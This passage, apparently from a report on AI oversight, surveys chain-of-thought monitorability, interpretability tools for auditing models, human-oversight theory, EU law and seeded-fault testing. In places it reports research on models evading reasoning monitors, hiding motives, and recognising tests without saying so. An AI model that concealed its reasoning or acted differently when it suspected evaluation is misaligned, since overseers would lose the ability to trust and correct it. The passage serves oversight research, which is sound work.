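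Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI also publish long documents about how their models should behave, and use them in training. An overseer cannot tell from such a document how well the training worked. The document is more useful as a statement of what the developer intended, which an auditor can compare with what the agent told customers.

### How much the written reasoning reveals

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. These steps become part of the model's input, so they can change what it does next, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But much of the network's computation never appears in the text, so the chain of thought is an incomplete record of how the model reached its choice.

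An agent's written reasoning is still valuable evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring this reasoning as potentially "far more effective" than monitoring only actions and outputs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) also recommend monitoring it, but warn that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed and that the method may be fragile.

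School mathematics is a good way to test whether written steps explain an answer, because a reader can check each step. Suppose a model writes that three parcels at £4 each cost £14, adds £3 for delivery and gives a total of £15. The total is right, but the written steps lead to £17, so something other than those steps must have produced it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, and more often on harder problems. This happened even though nobody had given the models a reason to hide anything.

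Other researchers have measured monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarises several of these studies. Guan and colleagues (2026) found that most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to evade monitors on tasks they could not do without writing out their reasoning. An auditor can therefore trust a model's written reasoning more when the model needs it to do the task.

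Fewer tasks now meet that condition. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied what drives such changes. They measured how well models solve problems without written steps and how well they control what their written steps contain. Both abilities should make a model harder to monitor.

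Models that learned to predict text better in their initial training were also better at solving problems without written steps, and some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could increase the model's control over its written steps, as could training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities "imperfect proxies" for monitorability, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

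This is less reassuring than OpenAI's March 2026 finding that models had surprisingly little control over their written reasoning, and even less after more post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training, so the two findings suggest opposite effects. The effect probably depends on what the developer rewards. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also reported that overseers can rely less on the visible reasoning of leading models than they once could.

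Developers can train models to write reasoning that is easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that training a model to keep its reasoning short can remove information that a monitor needs. It reports that training models to preserve information about the output in their reasoning substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it. In ordinary models, the same training helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. An auditor should ask whether the developer trained the model to make its reasoning useful for reaching an answer or to make it look a particular way, because reasoning trained to look a particular way is poor evidence.

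The auditor may not have the reasoning at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed what suppliers offered in May 2026. OpenAI gave its customers summaries of the reasoning and a count of its length, but not the original text. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary written by a model, but some of its models left the reasoning out by default. Some Claude models also decide for each request whether to reason in writing, so a trace can have gaps even when the company stores everything it receives. A company that may need to investigate a complaint about its refund agent has to choose these settings before the complaint arrives.

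### Recovering known rules from inside a model

If a model's account of its rules is missing or wrong, an inspector might look inside the network instead. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works, using models whose rules they knew because they had put them there.

The researchers generated random decision trees and trained a separate copy of Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion learned numbers, to follow each one. Each model received ten facts about a case and answered yes or no. The cases concerned buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. A tree of depth 1 had one question, while a tree of depth 4 had 15, with four on each path. The researchers trained 720 models, 20 for each combination of four depths, three topics and three kinds of explanation. They kept only those that answered more than 95% of validation cases correctly.

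A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The rest learned to give a confident but false reason, taken from a rule that used entirely different facts.

The inspectors were also language models. GPT-5.1 received a model's answers to ten random cases and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to the other 90 cases, and the score was the share of the model's answers it predicted correctly. In some runs GPT-5.1 also received the model's own explanation, or the output of one tool on the same ten cases.

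Zhong and colleagues compared every tool with simpler methods because a tool can seem to reveal a rule that the inspector could have found by asking. They proved a limit on how much a tool can add:

```
gain in best possible accuracy  <=  square root of (I / 2)
```

I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer to a new case, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the case itself provide. If the explanation gives the whole rule, I is zero and so is the gain. If I is 0.005 nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), the gain is at most five percentage points.

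The tools worked in different ways. Gradients measure how strongly a tiny change to each fact would shift the model between yes and no, and RelP is a refinement of the same idea. The logit lens converts the network's intermediate activity into the words it most favours. Sparse autoencoders split the activity into many features with short labels, and circuit tracing follows chains of such features towards the answer. These are the average scores:

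| What the inspector had besides the ten answers | Models that gave no explanation | Models that gave true ones | Models that gave false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
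| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true, but when the explanations were false, it was worse than having only the ten answers. RelP and gradients helped by about three to five points when explanations were absent or false, while the other tools made little difference or did slight harm.

Another baseline, a simple program that did not look inside the network, scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost matching the 78.7% of RelP, the best tool. The program assumed the rule was a tree and took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten answers. Knowing the rule's form therefore helped nearly as much as using RelP. An auditor of a real agent would not have that knowledge, because nobody expects the agent's policy to be a small tree.

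Deeper trees were much harder to recover. The next table covers the models that gave no explanation. Its last two columns give an F1 score for how well the inspector named the facts that the rule used. This score combines the share of named facts that the rule used with the share of the rule's facts that the inspector named, and reaches 100% only if both do.

| Depth | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy with RelP | F1, answers only | F1 with RelP |
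|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

At depth 4, RelP raised the F1 score by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6. The inspector had a better idea of which facts mattered, but still did not know the thresholds or how the questions fitted together. Always guessing a tree's more common answer would have been almost as accurate as the 60.8% achieved, because the researchers had balanced the trees so that each gave that answer between 50% and 60% of the time. Someone with the same tree on paper could predict the model nearly every time by answering four questions.

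Zhong and colleagues also used 80 of the car-buying models to examine why most of the tools failed. Which fact was being scored accounted for 46.8% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether the rule used that fact accounted for only another 2.3%. For RelP, the corresponding figures were 3.4% and 55.5%. So the logit lens mostly described the model's input, while RelP described what the model used to decide.

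The researchers then had a coding agent, Claude Code, look for a better method. It tried 78 versions in about 25 hours and discarded more than 45 attempts. The best version scored 82.7% on the car-buying models, compared with 80.7% for RelP, but most such gains were within the margin of error.

The study used small models and artificial rules, and it tested no human inspectors. Real auditors can choose their questions, which should help with deep trees, because ten random cases miss many branches. RelP's lead was about ten points with three cases and shrank as the number of cases grew, so an auditor who can query a model freely may gain less from RelP. But Zhong and colleagues argue that real audits will be harder in other ways, since the facts that affect a real agent's decisions may not come in ten labelled fields.

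### Translating internal activity into text

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a tool that turns a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text, into sentences anyone can read. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a good description preserves what the activation contained.

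Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measured the reconstruction like this:

```
score = 1 - (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)
```

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. Their tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, so converting the activation to text and back lost 20% to 40% of the variation. A high score also doesn't prove that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't require the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. They start both copies on ordinary summaries and limit how far training can change them, which keeps the descriptions readable.

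The researchers tested whether the descriptions had anything to do with the model's behaviour by editing one. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description of its activity at the end of the first line suggested that it would end the next with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured some, but not all, of what affected the output.

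The tool also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the foreign language well before the model used it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language. The investigation resembled the one in Pong, except that the descriptions gave the researchers a hypothesis to check rather than the rule itself.

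Anthropic then tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor with the tool, but without access to the training data, identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

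The descriptions can also show when a model treats a situation as a test. In a trial of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the descriptions showed signs that it suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. In samples of real use, fewer than 1% did. Nobody can check these figures directly, but the signs became less frequent when the researchers made test cases more realistic, as we would expect if the tool is measuring something real.

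Its worst weakness is that it invents things. One description of the carrot rhyme quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. A reader can catch this kind of error by checking the original, but can't check a false statement about the model's internal reasoning in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words. The tool also takes too much computation to run on the whole of a long record, because it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads.

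Simpler methods may also help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that examining single neurons, the network's smallest computing units, helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Researchers once hoped for a complete account of a network's mechanisms, which would have let an auditor inspect a language model almost as one inspects a program. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model has proved difficult, while translating its activity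 into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases monitors of deployed models on such tools, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

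## Judging whether inspection amounts to oversight

Reading a system's rules counts as oversight only if the reader can use what they learn to prevent harm. If an auditor finds a dangerous flaw in a drone's rules but nobody has to act on the finding, the drone can keep flying with the flaw.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have enough power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that suit the role. The delivery robot's operator lacks power if the stop command takes ten seconds to arrive, and lacks control over their own actions if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. An operator who earns a bonus for every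 parcel may have the wrong intentions.

Readable rules help only with knowledge, and they supply only part of what the operator needs to know. The operator also has to know the robot's state, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do. Sterz and colleagues add that a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. By the same reasoning, a company should not blame an operator who lacked any of the three.

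### Before release, during operation and after an incident

What a reader can achieve depends on when they read:

| When | Who reads | Usual time available | What the reader may be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | engineer or auditor | days or weeks | correct the rules or refuse the release |
| During operation | operator | seconds or minutes | stop the system or override one action |
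| After an incident | investigator or auditor | weeks or years | have the rules changed or the fleet withdrawn |

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who correct single outputs as they occur, people who redesign a system after studying many outputs, and compliance officers who enforce laws and contracts. They count all three kinds of work as oversight if somebody has the job of watching for risks and acting on them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, puts more weight on supervision during operation. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it calls this potentially the most consequential stage because the operator can still step in before a decision takes effect.

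This is also the stage where reading rules works worst. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 2 metres in 1.3 seconds, which is barely enough time to press a button. The operator can use the rules only if they have already learned them.

The EDPS quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial control rooms, *Ironies of Automation*, which explains the wider problem. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than a person, and then asks a person to check the machine. If the machine decides faster than the person can, the person cannot confirm that each decision followed the rules and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". A program can instead check each decision against the rules by replaying the logged inputs through them.

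Bainbridge also pointed out that even a motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Operators lose their manual skills when the machine does the work, so they take over in the hardest situations with the least practice. A very reliable system may therefore need the most expensive training, because its operators almost never have to intervene.

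Workload can defeat oversight even when nothing is urgent. Suppose each delivery robot asks for help three times an hour, and the operator needs four minutes to read the trace, check the rules and decide. Five robots take up the whole hour:

```
5 robots x 3 requests x 4 minutes = 60 minutes
```

If the company has one person oversee twenty robots, that person has one minute for each request and will probably approve most of them unread, even though the rules are as readable as before.

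Some operators have little real authority to override a system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

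Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how little a simple rule may help if an organisation does not want to find mistakes. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared people's tax records with the income they had reported while claiming benefits. It often spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and correctly reported no income, appeared to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Simple arithmetic was enough to reveal the flaw, but the EDPS reports that many employees issued debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

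The EDPS also describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who received recommendations from either a fair or a biased system. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the biased ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests above fairness. An auditor should therefore ask what happened the last time an operator stopped the system, and whether anybody suffered for it.

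Reading the rules after an incident gives the investigator plenty of time, but it can only prevent later incidents. That may be acceptable when a parcel arrives late, but less so when 500 robots share the faulty rule or the first failure could kill someone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewing what a system did becomes ineffective for managing risk when AI acts on its own, because nobody can predict its actions well enough to put controls in place beforehand. That objection is weaker for a short rule list, because an engineer can work out in advance what the system will do.

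Their other argument does apply to rule lists. A developer knows a system's limitations and its user knows the circumstances, but regulation assumes that one party has both knowledge and control. The robot's supplier may know that the distance sensor fails when wet, and the delivery company may know which streets flood, but neither could see the danger alone. An inspection before release should bring both together, along with someone who can refuse the release.

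### Should people be able to read systems that make high-stakes decisions?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using models people can read rather than explaining opaque models with readable surrogates. A surrogate that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary, and one that doesn't will sometimes mislead its readers, who cannot tell when. Rudin also denies that readability has to reduce accuracy. If the inputs already mean something to people, a thorough search will often find a readable model that predicts about as well as an opaque one.

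One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male                ->  arrest
else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 earlier offences  ->  arrest
else if more than 3 earlier offences           ->  arrest
otherwise                                      ->  no arrest
```

This list was about as accurate on records from Florida as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret. With the list, a defendant can check whether a clerk typed the right number of offences and see whether a correction would change the result. A lawyer can object that the top line treats men and women differently. Neither would know what to challenge if the formula were secret.

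Alex John London, a philosopher, takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a full explanation, because they have evidence that the drugs help. Many treatments with convincing explanations have turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that if an opaque system demonstrably makes better decisions, insisting on a readable one may lead to more deaths. On this view, regulators should require careful testing for a specific use and forbid untested uses.

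A case from pneumonia care is a hard test for both arguments. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, to help hospitals decide whom to treat at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the rule to send asthma patients home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk. The researchers decided not to use the network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had seen.

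Rudin's side can reply to London that this mistake would have improved the network's score on an ordinary accuracy test, since the patients in the test records had also received intensive care. A defender of testing can answer that this was the wrong test, because it showed that the network could predict deaths under existing care but not whether sending its low-risk patients home was safe. That answer is correct, but a reader found the danger before anyone had to run such a trial on patients, and the researchers also learned from the rule which trial to worry about.

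In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) defend opaque systems on different grounds, arguing that people with good character, trained judgement and a minimum of knowledge about a system can use it responsibly without understanding how it works. They imagine an opaque program that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. The guard needed independent evidence and time to consider it, and knowing the program's rules would have added little.

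The example is persuasive, but it works because the program cannot act alone. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that the same error in an autonomous weapon might lead to an attack that nobody could stop. Their argument also does not cover readable rule-based systems. They give philosophical reasons for trusting trained judgement but do not measure how often it catches a mistake.

Ben Green doubts that human supervision protects people, even when the supervisors can read the system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, that give people a role in supervising government algorithms. Green found that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform this role. Green also argues that such policies make matters worse, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying a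 human will check it, then blame a junior employee when the check fails.

Readable rules could make this problem worse. The arrest list is easy to understand, and a court might adopt it for that reason without asking whether anyone should lose their freedom over a prediction. Green would require the agency to justify the algorithm in writing, including evidence that the planned supervision works, and to win public approval before using it. If an algorithm violates basic rights or does not suit the decision, the agency should not use it even with a human in charge.

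Sterz and colleagues read the research less pessimistically. They cite cases in which operators caught automated errors, and call the overall results mixed. Green's criticism is also limited to people who review individual decisions as an algorithm makes them, such as a judge using a risk score. It does not cover an auditor who spends a month reading the rules before release, a kind of work that Green's own proposal would require.

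Experiments could settle part of the dispute. Rudin's case would weaken if the best readable model engineers could find after a serious search still caused clearly more harm than an opaque one, or if inspectors who could see the rules found no more faults than inspectors who could not. London's case would weaken if people reading a system's rules kept finding dangerous faults after it had passed good tests for its intended use. The Pong agent is one such case, although a game score is a much cruder test than London has in mind. To answer Green, an agency would have to show that its own staff, with their normal workload, catch enough errors to improve decisions.

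Experiments can't determine how much accuracy a society should give up so that people can challenge decisions about themselves. But many rule-based machines don't require this trade-off. If three readable lines drive the delivery robot as safely as a network would, London's argument gives the company no reason to choose the network.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The text of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

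- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

This list doesn't require readable rules, so a supplier could try to satisfy it with an opaque system that has good warnings and a stop button. Inspection before release is not enough by itself, because the article concerns the period of use. The article specifies little about numbers or methods, but for some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, it usually requires two qualified people to confirm each match separately.

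These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

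One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated. Auditors therefore have little official guidance on what counts as effective oversight.

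The AI Act may not cover hand-written rules. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on the Definition of an AI System* explains that the Act's introduction excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The delivery robot's three rules would therefore probably fall outside the Act, while a tree that a computer learned from data could fall inside. But the boundary is not clear-cut, since the 2026 regulation's list of technologies for approval bodies includes expert systems, and the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn that no complete list of AI systems is possible.

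Even if the robot used a learned policy, it would probably come under different legislation. Under the 2026 regulation, Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. A supplier may therefore be right that the AI Act does not apply and still have a duty to provide for oversight.

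The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision about them that has serious consequences. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. The case arose after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check.

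The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the procedure had used her data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company might satisfy the requirement by explaining how different data would have changed the outcome. If it wants to protect a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

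A printout of the decision logic could therefore fail this test. The scheduling program with five coefficients certainly would if it decided on loans. A customer would find it more useful to be told, "With one missed payment instead of two, you would have been accepted." A company can produce such a statement by changing one input and running its rules again, but it needs an accurate trace to do so.

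Military rules rely more on testing and interfaces. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, a display that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon may meet all these conditions even if its operator never sees its decision rules.

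International talks have not settled how much human control is enough. Countries in the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that people and machines must interact in ways that keep a weapon's use lawful, and that this interaction can happen at any stage of the weapon's life. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the meaning of control one of the group's most contentious subjects. In 2023, the countries told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a treaty conference in 2026.

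Puscas describes three practical ways to control such weapons: restricting their targets and other settings, restricting where people use them, and supervising them in use. Readable rules could help with target restrictions, because an inspector can check before an attack that the program contains them. Supervision is harder. Displays that explain an AI's reasoning may help operators understand it, but Puscas warns that the displays also complicate the job and can weaken control.

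### Does transparency improve oversight?

The EDPS lists "transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight" among common assumptions that can mislead. It argues that explanations usually concern routine decisions and may not reveal that a system is unsuited to an unusual case, when the operator is most needed. A clear explanation may even make a faulty system look sound.

As evidence, it cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described to them. Some received recommendations from a machine-learning system. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. The result resembles that of the apartment-price experiments, where people who could see a simple formula corrected its worst mistake less than people who could not see it.

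The criticism applies less to auditors, who have the complete decision logic rather than a few lines about one recommendation. The experiment also does not show that hiding an explanation would make a bad recommendation safe.

The EDPS includes systems with hand-written rules in its definition of automated decision-making, so its advice applies to them too. It wants organisations to give reviewers enough time and real authority, and to fix faulty systems instead of expecting people to catch their errors. An auditor can check whether these conditions exist on paper, but has to test whether they work.

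### A seeded-fault trial

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check a claim of oversight. An auditor can go through a checklist with items such as "there is a stop button". This is cheap but does not show that anybody would press the button in time. Alternatively, researchers can watch the people overseeing the system at work and record whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. This gives much better evidence but takes money and expertise, and the results may not transfer to another workplace.

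A seeded-fault trial is a fairly simple version of the second approach. Testers plant known faults in a system and count how many the inspectors find. Suppose the delivery company says that its auditor can find dangerous faults by reading the robot's rules before each release. An independent team prepares 40 versions of the software, 20 with one planted fault each and 20 with none. It first confirms in a simulator that every planted fault can cause a failure. The auditor receives the rules, the settings, a day's trace and the manual for each version, but does not know how many versions are faulty. A fault counts as found only if the auditor can explain it.

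A comparison inspector gets the same material and the same amount of time, but no rules. Without this comparison, the company could not tell whether the auditor had found a fault in the rules or would have noticed it in the trace anyway. Here is an invented result:

| Kind of fault | Example | Found with the rules | Found without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule error | the obstacle and battery rules are in the wrong order | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
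| Input fault | the distance reading has frozen at 5 m | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing rule | nothing tells the robot to call for help | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All faults | | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The auditor found 12 of the 20 faults, or 60%. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval for the auditor's true success rate is wide, running from about 36% to 81%. An auditor with a true rate below 36% would find 12 or more faults less than 2.5% of the time, as would one with a rate above 81% find 12 or fewer. The team would need about 92 faults to estimate a rate near 60% to within ten percentage points. Even a perfect score of 20 would leave an interval of about 83% to 100%.

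The separate rows are more useful than the total. This auditor is good at finding errors in the rules, mostly because it has the rules. Having them did not help it find frozen sensors or missing rules, so the company needs other protections against these, such as a monitor that compares two sensors. But five faults are too few for a firm conclusion, and the interval for missing rules runs from about 1% to 72%.

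The total also depends on the mixture of faults. If the team had planted five rule errors, five input faults and ten missing rules, the same success rates would have given

```
(5 x 0.9) + (5 x 0.4) + (10 x 0.2) = 8.5 faults, or about 43%
```

A supplier could raise the score to 90% by planting only rule errors. The mix of planted errors should match past incidents as closely as possible, and someone other than the supplier should choose it.

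Two inspectors are also too few to show that the rules made the difference. Suppose the auditor found everything the comparison inspector did, plus five more faults. If each of those five had been equally likely to go to either person, one of them would still have found all five about 6% of the time:

```
2 x (1/2)^5 = 1/16
```

The auditor may also simply be the better inspector. A convincing trial would assign several people to each group at random.

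The sound versions are needed to measure false alarms, because an auditor who rejected everything would find every fault. Suppose the auditor wrongly rejects 4 of the 20 sound versions, and in ordinary work one release in ten is faulty. Out of 100 releases, the auditor would reject 6 of the 10 faulty ones and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Three out of four rejections would be mistakes, so engineers might soon start to ignore the auditor's rejections.

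If the company claims that its operators provide oversight during use, the operators need a separate trial. The testers could introduce faults in a simulator or on a closed route during ordinary shifts, with the usual manager, delivery targets and number of robots. A fault should count as caught only if the operator stops the robot before it does harm. Operators who know about the trial will be more alert than usual, so the testers should spread a few faults over many shifts and treat the score as an overestimate.

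The company should set the pass mark before the trial. Langer and colleagues warn that without clear standards, people can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. They leave open how often to repeat such tests, but an update to the rules or a change of staff would be a sensible reason to repeat one, because either could change the result.

### Faults that nobody thought to plant

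Software engineers sometimes use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If an auditor finds 60% of the planted faults and also three real ones that nobody knew about, the estimate is

```
3 / 0.60 = 5 real faults in total, so 2 remain
```

Across the full interval for the auditor's success rate, the total could be from about four to eight. The true uncertainty is greater, because that range doesn't account for the luck in finding the three real faults.

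The estimate is also valid only if real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. This is doubtful, because people can plant only the faults they can imagine, and inspectors with similar training will tend to imagine the same ones. For example, the engineers who missed the two-spike flaw behind Qantas flight 72 would probably not have thought to plant it.

Testers can widen the range of faults by taking some from other companies' accidents or asking people outside the project to invent some. They can also use a computer to generate faults at random, so that the faults don't depend on what the engineers expect. But the computer can vary only the inputs and settings that somebody has included. If nobody included the state of the pavement, the generated tests will never send the delivery robot towards wet cement.
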